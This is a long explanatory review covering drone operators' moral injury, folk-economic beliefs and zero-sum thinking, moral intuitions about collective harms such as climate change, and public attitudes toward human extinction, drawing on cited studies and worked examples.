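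When drones came into use, critics warned of what one called "a playstation mentality to killing". Enemark notes in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* that the few operators who have spoken publicly generally reject the comparison with video games. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews with current and former crew members of British Reaper drones and their partners. One pilot described watching a man for weeks as he ate, drove to the mosque and played with his children. After the strike, the crew stayed to see his wife and children receive the body. Almost all the crew members Lee interviewed described a racing heart or a surge of adrenaline around a strike. Two said they had become unable to kill even a lawful target.

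Some operators also report *moral injury*. The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means lasting distress after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. Reactions varied widely, however. One experienced crew member felt "absolutely cold" during a strike, and another man missed the work.

Surveys suggest that severe psychological trouble is not especially common among drone operators. Enemark cites a study of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in which 4.3 percent had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 percent of military personnel returning from deployment. Enemark argues that such a diagnosis can miss moral injury. The rates may also be too low if operators hide their problems. For *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?* (2024), Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers interviewed 11 people familiar with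 drone pilots' work, who thought the pilots' distance from the battlefield made them more likely to be stigmatized for psychological trouble.

The interviews are strong evidence that distance alone does not make people indifferent to killing, but much weaker evidence that remote killing is as hard as killing by hand. Most of these crews fired when ordered to, and a person can find it easy to press a button but hard to live with the result. Some of their distress also came from exhaustion, or from watching a beheading they could not stop, rather than from an aversion to killing.

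The interviews also don't fit a simple version of the learning account, which predicts that operators who repeatedly see a button press end in a death will come to dread the button. Some found the work harder over time, but for others the physical reaction to a strike faded. One sensor operator told Lee that he hated having killed people and also hated that he now seemed able to live with it. Approval from colleagues and the belief that a strike protected soldiers on the ground may have counteracted the aversion, so the interviews are not a clean test of the account.

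### Meters, visibility or mechanism

Physical distance alone seems to have very little effect. Moving the trapdoor switch did not change people's judgments, and moving the ladybug machine to another state did not significantly change how many insects the students killed.

The physical means of killing is the best-supported explanation for how people judge killings they have only read about, and the effect of personal force has held up in a very large replication. There is little evidence that the means also governs what people do. Many drone operators find the killing disturbing even though they use no muscular force on their targets, so our reluctance to kill cannot come only from an aversion to violence by hand.

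How people act probably depends more on whether the victim is visibly present. That would explain why obedience fell most clearly when Milgram's learner entered the room, and why someone who has watched one man for weeks can find his death hard to bear. But a video link only partly substitutes for presence, since students who watched the ladybugs on a screen killed more of them than students who were in the room with them. The worry that technology makes killing easy is therefore most plausible for weapons whose users see no one at all, such as a cruise missile that an aircrew can release from 500 kilometers away.

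## Do intuitions about fair exchange mislead people about market economies?

A shopper who buys an imported shirt helps to pay a worker abroad and may help to put someone in her own country out of a job. Hardly anyone can observe these effects, but most people have opinions about them. *Folk-economic beliefs* are the views that people without training in economics hold about how an economy works, such as the belief that imports make a country poorer.

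Boyer remarks in *How People Think about the Economy* (2021) that economists generally only point out the mistaken assumptions behind such beliefs. In *Folk-economic beliefs* (2017), Boyer and Petersen try to explain where the beliefs come from. They doubt that ignorance alone explains them, because people who know nothing about a subject should have vague or random opinions, as most of us do about quantum mechanics. Self-interest does not fully explain them either, since many people who benefit from cheap goods still think markets are harmful. Boyer and Petersen propose that economic news triggers mental systems that evolved for dealing with known partners in small groups.

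### From a headline to a belief

Their model has four steps:

1. A piece of news matches the kind of information that some mental system responds to. The match can be superficial, just as a few lines in a cartoon can set off our ability to recognize faces.
2. The system automatically produces an intuition, such as a sense that someone is cheating. The person is not aware of how it arose.
3. The person looks for reasons that would explain the intuition, and so arrives at an explicit belief.
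4. Beliefs that fit people's intuitions are easier to remember and pass on, so they spread.

People therefore learn their opinions about tariffs from politicians, journalists and neighbors rather than being born with them. Some of the opinions they hear seem more convincing because of how the mind already works.

| News about | What it sets off | Belief that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | Rivalry between groups | Trade with foreigners makes us poorer |
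| Immigration | Rivalry, and suspicion of newcomers who benefit before they have contributed | Immigrants take our jobs, or live on our welfare |
| Welfare payments | Detection of free riders, and readiness to share with the unlucky | Welfare is necessary, but lazy people abuse it |
| Rising rents | Detection of cheats | Rent control will keep housing cheap |
| Wages and profits | A sense that whoever works on a thing has a claim to it | Labor is what gives goods their value |
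| Dealings with strangers | Preference for partners with a known reputation | Markets are bad for society |

The model also predicts what people will overlook. A landlord who raises the rent without improving the apartment resembles a cheat, who takes more and gives nothing extra. But none of these systems deals with where the supply of apartments comes from, so people may not consider that owners will offer fewer apartments if rents are capped. Boyer and Petersen acknowledge that economists disagree about the size of this effect, and that nobody has directly tested their explanation of why people overlook it.

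Their account of welfare has better support. In one set of experiments, Petersen had people in Denmark and the United States read about various individuals and later tested which ones they confused with each other. In both countries, people mixed up lazy welfare recipients with people who cheat their friends, and unlucky recipients with people who return favors. In another study, Scandinavians supported welfare more than Americans did, but the difference disappeared when both groups read two sentences indicating whether a particular recipient was lazy or unlucky. This is good evidence that people in very different welfare states judge recipients in similar ways, though it is not much evidence about how they think about imports.

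### How both countries can gain from imports

Boyer and Petersen suggest that people think of nations as rival groups and assume that whatever benefits a rival hurts their own side. This is an example of *zero-sum thinking*, the assumption that one party's gain must be another's loss. The assumption is correct when two bands want the same hunting ground, but it can be wrong about trade.

Suppose that a rich country has 100 workers, each of whom can make 4 shirts or grow 4 sacks of grain in a week. A poor country has 200 workers, each of whom can make 2 shirts or grow 1 sack. The rich country's workers are better at both jobs, but they give up a sack of grain for each shirt they make, whereas the poor country's workers give up only half a sack. At first, each country puts half its workers on each job. Then each does only the job at which it gives up less, so the rich country grows grain and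 the poor country makes shirts, and they trade 200 shirts for 150 sacks.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 200 shirts, 200 sacks | 200 shirts, 100 sacks |
| Each makes one product | 0 shirts, 400 sacks | 400 shirts, 0 sacks |
| After the exchange | 200 shirts, 250 sacks | 200 shirts, 150 sacks |

Both countries end up with as many shirts as before and 50 more sacks of grain. Economists call this principle *comparative advantage*. A citizen of the rich country might hear only that all 50 shirtmaking jobs have gone and that foreigners are doing better. If she assumes that their gain is her country's loss, she will conclude that trade has made it poorer. Her share of the benefit is half a sack, which she may not notice or connect with trade. The rich country benefits from importing goods it could make for itself, which many people believe is impossible.

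### Who gains when Sally buys a shirt?

If rivalry between nations causes the suspicion of trade, people should not mind trade within their own country. Boyer and Petersen predict that Americans may feel threatened by Chinese prosperity but will not find it plausible that development in Vermont damages Texas. But *Why Do People Believe in a Zero-Sum Economy?* (Johnson, 2018) reports that people thought Arizona was "losing" to Iowa when Arizonans bought shoes made in Iowa, though less so than when the shoes came from Thailand. Rivalry may make people more suspicious of trade, but something else must cause part of the suspicion.

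In *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018) asked 100 people online about 12 ordinary exchanges and analyzed the answers of the 86 who passed their checks. In one exchange, Sally pays Tony $30 for a shirt. Participants rated how well off each person was afterwards, from −5 (worse than before) to 5 (better). They thought the buyer had lost in 32 percent of purchases and the seller in only 6 percent. When two people swapped goods without money, participants often thought that neither was better or worse off.

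Johnson and colleagues think that people are intuitive *mercantilists*, who value money above the things it can buy. (Mercantilism was the old doctrine that a nation grows rich by accumulating gold.) They also argue that if our minds evolved for barter, people should see its benefits more easily than those of buying and selling, but the participants did not. That argument is rather weak because the swaps were odd. One person traded a Burger King hamburger for a McDonald's hamburger, and it is hard to say what either trader gained.

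"Zero-sum" also overstates what most participants believed about purchases. The buyer's and seller's ratings added up to no overall gain in only about 19 percent of cases. More often, participants thought that Tony gained more than Sally lost.

The supplement to the longer published version, *Win–Win Denial* (2021), describes further experiments, and the studies together had 1,188 participants. When one experiment added only a reason such as "because she wanted the shirt", participants thought the buyer lost in 13 percent of purchases, down from 32 percent. Anyone who buys a shirt presumably wants it, so many participants in the first study had probably not considered the purchase from Sally's point of view.

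Another experiment checked whether people had taken "better off" to mean "richer". The researchers explained that the phrase covered pleasure and convenience as well as money, and excluded anyone who then failed a short test. When given no further prompt, the remaining 69 participants still thought that buyers lost in about 41 percent of purchases.

These mistakes do not obviously require a psychology that evolved in small groups. Ross (2018) argues in *Folk-economics* that evidence for an inherited system would have to show an active structure in the mind. Otherwise, people may just hold a belief that their experience has never corrected. For instance, a family that spends more than it earns does get poorer, and someone might reasonably assume the same of a country that imports more than it exports.

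### What families learn about other people's gains

The anthropologist George Foster proposed in the 1960s that many peasant societies have an "image of limited good". He had studied rural Mexico, where people seemed to believe that one person could prosper only at another's expense. Where land is fixed and technology hardly changes, that belief may be fairly accurate.

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, looked for similar effects of experience among about 20,400 US residents, whom they surveyed between 2020 and 2023. Respondents said how far they agreed that gains for one ethnic group, income class or trading country come at the expense of others, and that noncitizens' gains come at the expense of citizens. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, so the researchers combined the answers into an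 index from 0 to 1. They then compared it with what respondents reported about their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents:

- **Mobility:** People whose families had moved up in relative income were less zero-sum. One step up a five-step scale from parents to respondent went with an index 0.022 lower, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.
- **Immigration:** Immigrants scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than people without recent immigrant ancestors. Their children also scored lower.
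- **Enslavement:** Black respondents were the most zero-sum group on average, and those who reported an enslaved ancestor scored slightly higher than other Black respondents. People of other races who reported enslaved ancestors also scored higher. (Respondents could count indentured servitude, internment and imprisonment in concentration camps.)

Memory could produce some of these associations, because someone who already sees society as exploitative may be more likely to describe an ancestor as enslaved. However, Chinoy and colleagues also used census records, which show how much slavery there was in a place without relying on family memory. People thought in more zero-sum terms if they, their parents or their grandparents had grown up in counties where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860.

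Slow growth seems to matter in other countries too. The World Values Survey asks people to choose a point between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". Chinoy and colleagues compared people from the same country born in different years, and those who experienced faster economic growth in their first 20 years gave less zero-sum answers. The difference was small, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for growth that was five percentage points a year faster. The experience account also predicts that people whose families had moved down would be more zero-sum, but this was not clear in the American data.

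Even so, a theory that relies mainly on what all human minds share has difficulty explaining these differences. *Sense or non sense* makes this criticism of Boyer and Petersen's model and recommends combining it with theories in which genes and culture evolve together. Natural selection could have prepared people to learn from their surroundings whether another person's success is a threat. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that zero-sum beliefs can also outlast the conditions that made them accurate, which they call a cultural mismatch. Such a belief may have been suited to the county where a person's grandparents lived, rather than to the life of ancestral foragers.

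### When the suspicion is justified

Some popular beliefs about trade are partly right. In the two-country example, the rich country gains because all 50 shirtmakers find work growing grain. If none of them did, and the country still bought 200 shirts for 150 sacks, it would have 50 sacks left instead of the 200 it had before. At least 38 of the 50 must find farm work for the country as a whole to gain, and the other 12 might still be ruined.

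The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found losses of this kind in the United States. Areas whose industries competed most with Chinese imports lost jobs and income, and many had not recovered years later. Johnson and colleagues cite a panel of economists, 95 percent of whom agreed that the long-run gains from freer trade are much larger than any effects on employment. A country can gain greatly overall while some of its towns lose heavily, so a laid-off shirtmaker may well be correct that trade made her poorer. She would be mistaken only if she concluded that every gain for foreigners is a loss for her country.

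The argument that both sides gain from an exchange also assumes that neither side was deceived or forced. Slavery enriched enslavers by taking from the people they enslaved, and a seller who hides a car's faults gains at the buyer's expense. People whose families have lived through such things know that some fortunes are made by force or deception.

Other objections to markets may be judgments about fairness rather than factual mistakes. *Fairness, more than any other cognitive mechanism, is what explains the content* (2018), a commentary on Boyer and Petersen, proposes that fairness is probably the main source of folk-economic beliefs. A person who calls a trade deal bad may accept that it raises total income and still object to who receives the money, and correcting her economics would not answer that objection.

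### Hayek and the morals of the band

In a 1976 lecture, *The Atavism of Social Justice*, Hayek explained why he regarded this kind of objection as a primitive instinct. He argued that members of small bands pursued common goals and shared what they caught. In a market, by contrast, nobody decides what everyone will earn. Incomes result from many separate transactions, and Hayek held that only a person's deliberate conduct can be just or unjust. He also argued that people learn from prices and wages where their work is wanted, so a government that tried to pay everyone what they deserved would destroy the information on which a large economy depends. He did accept a guaranteed minimum income for people who could not support themselves.

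Critics charge that Hayek presented a political program as biology. People's readiness to exchange goods and choose their own partners may be just as old as their wish to share. Boyer notes that the economist Paul Rubin emphasizes the readiness to trade and choose partners, and finds support in human evolution for free exchange, whereas the philosopher Peter Singer emphasizes mutual help and finds support for generous welfare. Boyer thinks both are right about people's motives, so those motives do not favor either program.

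Hayek may also have misdescribed the instinct. Foragers tend to share large game widely, but they share gathered food, which depends less on luck, mostly with close relatives. Even where the norm is to share with everyone, people who give more tend to receive more. Modern people also accept unequal shares if they think those who got less were cheating. The evolved intuition therefore seems to be mostly about helping the unlucky and refusing to support free riders. Many market societies already try to do both through unemployment insurance.

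Hayek's point about prices does not depend on any of this evolutionary history. Economists can study cities that have capped rents to find out whether a cap reduces the supply of apartments. A voter who supports a cap because she wants poor tenants to have homes has a reason to care about the answer.

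## Do moral intuitions register harms that many people cause together?

Buying an imported shirt also adds a little carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, as does driving to the store or heating a home. Billions of people do such things every day, and together they are warming the planet. Yet hardly anyone feels as guilty about driving to a store as about stealing from it. A popular explanation is that moral feelings evolved for harms that one person does to another, and respond weakly when many people each contribute almost nothing.

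### An agent, an intention, a victim and a visible cause

People find it easiest to blame someone when they can see who acted, whether that person meant to do it, who was harmed and how the act caused the harm. The philosopher Dale Jamieson describes a series of cases in which Jill ends up without a bicycle, but it gets harder to say that Jack wronged her as these features become less clear. In the first, Jack steals her bicycle and has plainly wronged her. In the next, Jack is one of many strangers who, acting independently, each take one part of it. In another, he orders a used bicycle from a shop, which starts a chain of events that ends with the loss of Jill's bicycle on another continent. In the last, Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up the materials for making bicycles.

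Climate change combines all of these complications. Billions of people contribute to it as a side effect of getting to work or keeping warm. Scientists can estimate how much warming raised the odds of a heat wave, but they can't trace the harm to particular emitters, and many of the victims are not yet born. Still, some features of a typical wrong are partly present. A driver who knows what exhaust does can't plead ignorance, and an oil company is an agent that people find quite easy to blame.

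Gilbert (2006), in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, argues that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks:

- Someone intends the threat.
- It offends people's moral feelings, as breaches of rules about food and sex do.
- It is immediate.
- It develops fast enough for people to notice the change.

Gilbert, a psychologist, made this argument in a newspaper essay that cites no experiments. His main evidence is that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody, than about influenza, which killed at least 250,000 people a year. But governments have acted on a threat without these features. In 1987 they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, a slow, invisible and unintended harm. Manufacturers could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, while some fossil fuels can't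 yet be replaced as cheaply.

In *Climate change and moral judgement* (2012), the psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff list six obstacles to seeing climate change as a moral issue. It is abstract, so it arouses little feeling, and nobody intends it. People who feel accused defend themselves, and uncertainty lets people hope for the best. The issue has also become a mark of political loyalty, and the victims are distant in space and time.

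The experimental evidence is stronger for some of these obstacles than for others. Many studies have found that people judge intended harms more severely than unintended ones. On uncertainty, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had people read sentences from United Nations climate reports. Readers took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the official definition of more than 90 percent. On political loyalty, Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010) found that Republicans were less willing to pay a surcharge for carbon when the researchers called it a tax rather than an offset, whereas the label made little difference to Democrats.

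The evidence about victims is weaker. *How do you make an effective moral case for climate action?* quotes Markowitz's summary that people's moral judgment is tuned to intentional acts that harm "identifiable victims". But in the large recent experiments on giving, people gave little or no more to identified victims than to unidentified ones. Evidence that an obstacle affects people's judgments also doesn't show that they would emit less without it.

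### The harmless torturers

People may also fail to condemn small contributions to a large harm because they believe that one contribution makes no difference. *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984) tests this belief with an imaginary case. Each of a thousand torturers used to have his own victim, and turned up the current on that victim's machine in a thousand tiny steps until the victim was in agony. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up the current by one tiny step on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

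Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains the appeal of the torturer's excuse with a case in which a thousand people each have one switch that increases the electric current through a single victim. If 778 people have flipped their switches, the victim is in considerable pain, but he would feel the same if only 777 had. The last switch increased the current without changing how he feels, which is what matters morally. Each of the thousand can truthfully say this about their own switch, whatever the others do, even though together they take him from no pain to agony.

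Parfit originally offered two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. Either pain can get worse without the victim noticing, so that a thousand tiny increases add up to one great harm, or each torturer is guilty because he belongs to a group that inflicts great suffering. Parfit (1988) withdrew the second explanation in *What We Together Do*. He imagines a torturer's innocent nephew who visits on a holiday and presses the button once. Many people think the nephew does nothing wrong, since nobody else is torturing anyone that day. Parfit then supposes that the machines are already half charged. He argues that whether other torturers or lightning charged them can't matter to the nephew's guilt, because his press has the same effect on the victims either way.

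This is persuasive only if the nephew's press has some effect on how the victims feel. Someone who doubts that it does could agree about the lightning and still conclude that the nephew is innocent in both cases.

Parfit accepts that some contributions do nothing. In another of his examples, many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert, and each pint gives every man one more drop. If the cart is full, the next pint spills and helps nobody. Each further tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, so the atmosphere is not like a full cart.

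### A small chance of a large harm

A second way to answer "my act makes no difference" is to consider what an act might do. Parfit calculates the *expected goodness* of an act by multiplying the value of each possible effect by its probability and adding the results. If an act has a 50 percent chance of saving 20 people and a 20 percent chance of killing 5, its expected goodness is 0.5 × 20 − 0.2 × 5, or 9 lives.

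Kagan applies this reasoning to buying a chicken. Suppose that a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 causes a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected result of her purchase is one death. More generally, suppose that n people act, that one unknown act among them triggers a total harm B, and that their acts produce a total benefit g, shared equally among them. Then

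expected value of one act = g/n − B/n

which is negative whenever the total harm is greater than the total benefit.

*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) rejects this answer. One reason for doubt is that supply chains contain buffers, an argument that *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses and disputes. Suppose a farm's weekly sales always stay close to 10,000 birds, and it changes its output, by 1,000 birds at a time, only when sales fall below 9,000 or rise above 11,000. A shopper who knows this may put her chance of triggering a change at one in a million rather than one in a thousand. Her purchase would then cause an expected thousandth of a death, which her enjoyment of the meal might outweigh.

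The torture machine seems to have no trigger, but Kagan argues that it must have one. If someone asks the victim after every switch whether he is in pain, he will say no at the beginning and yes at the end, so some switch must change his answer. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that this doesn't follow, because "in pain" may have no sharp boundary. If someone plucks a man's hairs one at a time, an observer will start calling him bald after some particular hair, but losing that hair did not make him bald.

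*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post replying to Nefsky, argues that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large ones, and that the expected harm is about the same either way. This seems right as long as the victim's pain has an exact amount after each switch. The thousand switches must then add up to the whole agony, so on average each contributes a thousandth of it. Nefsky's objection is still serious for anyone who thinks pain has no exact amount.

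### One drive and one lifetime

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He finds no moral principle that forbids it. Staying at home would not prevent any particular storm or drought, and he compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood anyway. He thinks climate change is a grave moral problem, but he concludes that governments have to solve it and that citizens' main duty is to make them do so.

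The physical effect of one drive is tiny. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45°C. A 25-mile drive emits roughly 10 kilograms, which would warm it by less than a hundred-trillionth of a degree.

In *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, the philosopher John Nolt (2011) estimates that an average American accounts, over a lifetime, for about one two-billionth of total current and near-term emissions. If that total causes serious suffering or death for four billion people over the next thousand years, the American's share of the harm is two people.

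Nolt's figure also gives a rough estimate of the harm done by the Sunday drive. If lifetime emissions are 1,600 tonnes and each serious harm takes 40 years of healthy life from its victim, the drive's expected harm is the loss of about four hours of somebody's life, because it produces one part in 160,000 of the lifetime total. Another philosopher, Avram Hiller, reached a similar result and compared the drive to ruining someone's afternoon.

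Nolt calls his estimate crude, and he assumes the figure of four billion victims. He also divides the total harm among emitters, a method Kagan rejects. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each one's "share" is five lives, but the same 25 would have been saved without any one of them. This objection is less damaging for carbon dioxide, because warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions and there is no buffer to absorb one person's contribution, as there can be in meat supply chains. Sinnott-Armstrong is probably right that nobody will ever trace a flood to his exhaust, but it doesn't follow that the expected harm is zero.

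### What people say and what they do

Most people appear to care about climate change, which suggests that moral intuition does register collective harm. In the Global Climate Change Survey, which Peter Andre and three other economists published in 2024, nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries were interviewed. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their income every month to fight global warming, 86 percent said people in their country should try to fight it, and 89 percent wanted their government to do more. The economists told Evans (2024), in *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*, that a majority was willing to contribute in 114 of the countries, but that in 110 countries most people thought the willing were a minority.

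The economists think this misperception matters because most people are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute more when they expect others to. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes a later test of that idea by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, who studied more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In the first of five experiments, the researchers asked participants whether they would give 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the opportunity to donate.

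| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to give 1 percent of income, 125 countries | 69% | 43% |
| Willing to give 1 percent to WWF | 37% | 34% |
| Gave it when they had the opportunity | 4% | 23% |

People underestimated how many others were willing to contribute but greatly overestimated how many gave. Tiede and colleagues think people skew their guesses about any proportion toward the middle, so at least part of the error is unrelated to climate. Telling some participants that 68 percent of people were willing to contribute increased their own stated willingness but not their giving. Tiede and colleagues acknowledge that more time and a choice of charity might have raised the 4 percent donation rate.

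Purchases show a similar gap. *Willingness-to-pay for carbon dioxide offsets* (Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues, 2022) examined 63,520 bookings with a European airline. Passengers paid to offset emissions for only 4.46 percent of those bookings, according to Skift's *Flyers Not Willing to Pay Extra for Green Travel on Airlines*.

Rodemeier (2023), in *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, ran an experiment with about 255,000 customers of a German grocery delivery service. They could pay 24 cents to offset the 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide from a delivery. When the same 24 cents offset four times as much, no more customers bought the offset. But when the company pointed out that it was paying for the extra offset, purchases rose by 22 percent. Many customers apparently cared about the effect but did not know what a kilogram of carbon dioxide meant. Even the informed customers valued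 offsetting a tonne at €16 on average, whereas people in a related survey said they would pay €200.

### Missing concern or bad incentives?

Low voluntary payments do not show that people lack moral concern. Suppose a billion people could each cut their emissions at a cost of $100 a year, and each person's cut would produce benefits worth $300, spread evenly over all billion. Someone who acts alone pays $100 and gets back far less than a cent, but if everyone acts, each person gets back $300. So even a completely selfish person would have reason to vote for a law that makes everyone cut emissions, and to do nothing until it passes. Someone who cares about strangers a tenth as much as about herself would also vote for the law but not act alone, because her own cut would cost her $100 and she would value the $300 of benefits to others at only $30. She would act alone only if she gave strangers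 at least a third of the weight she gives herself.

The example leaves out the future people who will receive many of the benefits but cannot vote. It still fits the general pattern, in which nearly nine in ten people want their government to do more but few pay for offsets. Differences between rich and poor also suggest that cost matters. *Income differences in high-carbon activities, climate perceptions and behavioral willingness* (Steentjes 2026) reports a 2023 British survey in which people with higher incomes felt about as much concern, guilt and responsibility as others, but flew more and were less willing to cut back on flying.

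Collective harm also predates modern life. Kagan imagines a village that lives off a small lake, where taking one extra fish does no damage but taking several dozen makes the population collapse. Neighbors there can see who takes too much. People today get angry at a neighbor who waters a lawn during a drought, although the water makes no perceptible difference to the reservoir. Their sense of fairness can evidently respond to a tiny contribution to a shared harm if there is a rule and they can see who breaks it. Few places have a rule about how much carbon dioxide a person may emit.

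However, people can say that a government should do more without having to pay for it, and votes on laws have had mixed results. In 2021, 51.6 percent of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and plane tickets. Two years later, 59 percent approved a target of net-zero emissions by 2050, with subsidies and no new taxes. Because a law binds every citizen, voters need not worry that their neighbors will not pay, so the first vote suggests that many people's concern was weaker than their dislike of the cost. But Switzerland produces only about a thousandth of the world's emissions, and its voters could not make any other country follow.

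## Why does concern for future generations and human extinction seem weak?

Many of the people climate change will harm are not yet born, and no one would be born after a large enough catastrophe. Parfit (1984) asks how bad extinction would be by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that leaves 1 percent alive, but he believed the difference between that war and extinction is "very much greater".

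Parfit's reason is that so much of history may still be to come. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole span were a day, civilization would so far have lasted less than half a second. He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret all the lost happy lives. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would regret the loss of future science, art and moral progress.

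### What people say about the three outcomes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They changed "peace" to "no catastrophe" and had the smaller catastrophe kill 80 percent of people, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last, and these participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or between 80 percent dying and extinction. Those who chose the second difference were counted as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

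The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British adults to five versions of the question and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students.

| Version of the question | British adults | US adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, no further detail | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
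| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder that only extinction rules out a long future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

So Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focused on the people killed, and by that measure the smaller catastrophe causes most of the harm. Few people grieve for individual zebras, so they may find it easier to think about the loss of the species. The sterility scenario also involves no human deaths, but its effect on Americans' judgments was not statistically significant.

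The reminder about the future had a larger effect, which suggests that many people had not considered it, though the reminder also came close to suggesting an answer. The plain version leaves out whether the survivors recover, and someone who expects them to live in permanent misery has less reason to think extinction would be much worse. The version with the happy future includes both a full recovery and happiness, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

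Schubert and colleagues also put the question to 71 people who considered reducing extinction risk the most important cause. Of those who read the plain version and gave the usual ranking, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that answers to the question are related to what people do, though many of these participants had presumably met Parfit's argument before.

### A priority, but not the top one

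Few researchers have studied these attitudes. ORI's *The End of the World*, a project that began in 2025, calls the literature "scanty". The main later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), surveyed people in the United States and China about priorities rather than Parfit's comparison. About two-thirds or slightly more in each sample thought extinction in the next century would be bad, and 7 to 9 percent thought it would be good.

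Measured concern about extinction depends heavily on the question. When asked about extinction alone, 63 percent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. In an experiment, some participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but did not significantly change how people divided resources between extinction and other problems. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences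 also left priorities unchanged. People apparently do not derive their priorities in any simple way from the probabilities they report.

### Time, doubt, victims and rarity

People may care less about a harm just because it will happen later. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (Agneman, Henriks et al., 2024), Swedish adults divided imaginary resources between people living today and people living in 2100, 2300 and 2500. The average share fell with each later date. The curve that best fit their choices gave extra weight to the present and then declined with time, but it fit only slightly better than a constant discount rate.

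Some discounting is reasonable, because the future beneficiaries may not exist. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model, treats the risk of extinction as a reason to consume early, whereas people can partly offset the risk of their own deaths by having children. But extinction risk justifies only modest discounting at the probabilities most people give. If the risk is 5 percent per century, the median American estimate, humanity has a 77 percent chance of surviving 500 years. A benefit 500 years away should therefore lose about a quarter of its value because of extinction risk, rather than nearly all of it. Discounting lives merely because they come later is harder to defend. *Should Severity Assessments in Healthcare Priority Setting be Risk- and Time-Sensitive?* compares a woman who will die in a month with another who will die at the same age in 20 years, and finds no rational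 reason to call the later death less bad.

Discounting also does not fully explain the answers about extinction. Discounting the future means considering it and giving it little weight, but people whose answers change after a short reminder may not have considered it at all.

Few people doubt that the risk can be reduced. In one of the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 92 percent of Americans thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly. But another sample rated governments' ability to reduce it at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and ordinary citizens' ability at only 3.0. The low rating for citizens could explain why people do little themselves, but not how they rank the three outcomes, since ranking them requires no action.

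The lack of an identifiable victim is also a doubtful explanation, since large experiments have found that identifying a victim barely affects giving. Extinction would have identifiable victims anyway, because it would kill everyone a person knows, though the people it would prevent from being born never come to mind.

People also don't seem to dismiss extinction for lack of a precedent, even though they often judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples. The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, compared with 6 percent in a survey of experts cited by Coleman and colleagues. These estimates are not very stable. The course in probabilities lowered the median from 12 to 5 percent, and in an earlier study, only 3 percent of participants expected extinction within a century.

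### Do possible people have claims?

Someone can also think carefully about the future and conclude that extinction is not uniquely bad. On this view, morality concerns only people who exist or will exist, so a person who is never conceived is not deprived of anything. Similarly, a couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong the child they might have had. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the billions who would never be born as a result would not be victims. This is a philosophical position rather than a bias, and experiments cannot refute it.

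The position allows strong duties to people who will be born. In *The Further Future*, Parfit gives the example of a man who leaves a trap on his land, and ten years later it maims a five-year-old. The man is to blame, although the child did not exist when he set the trap.

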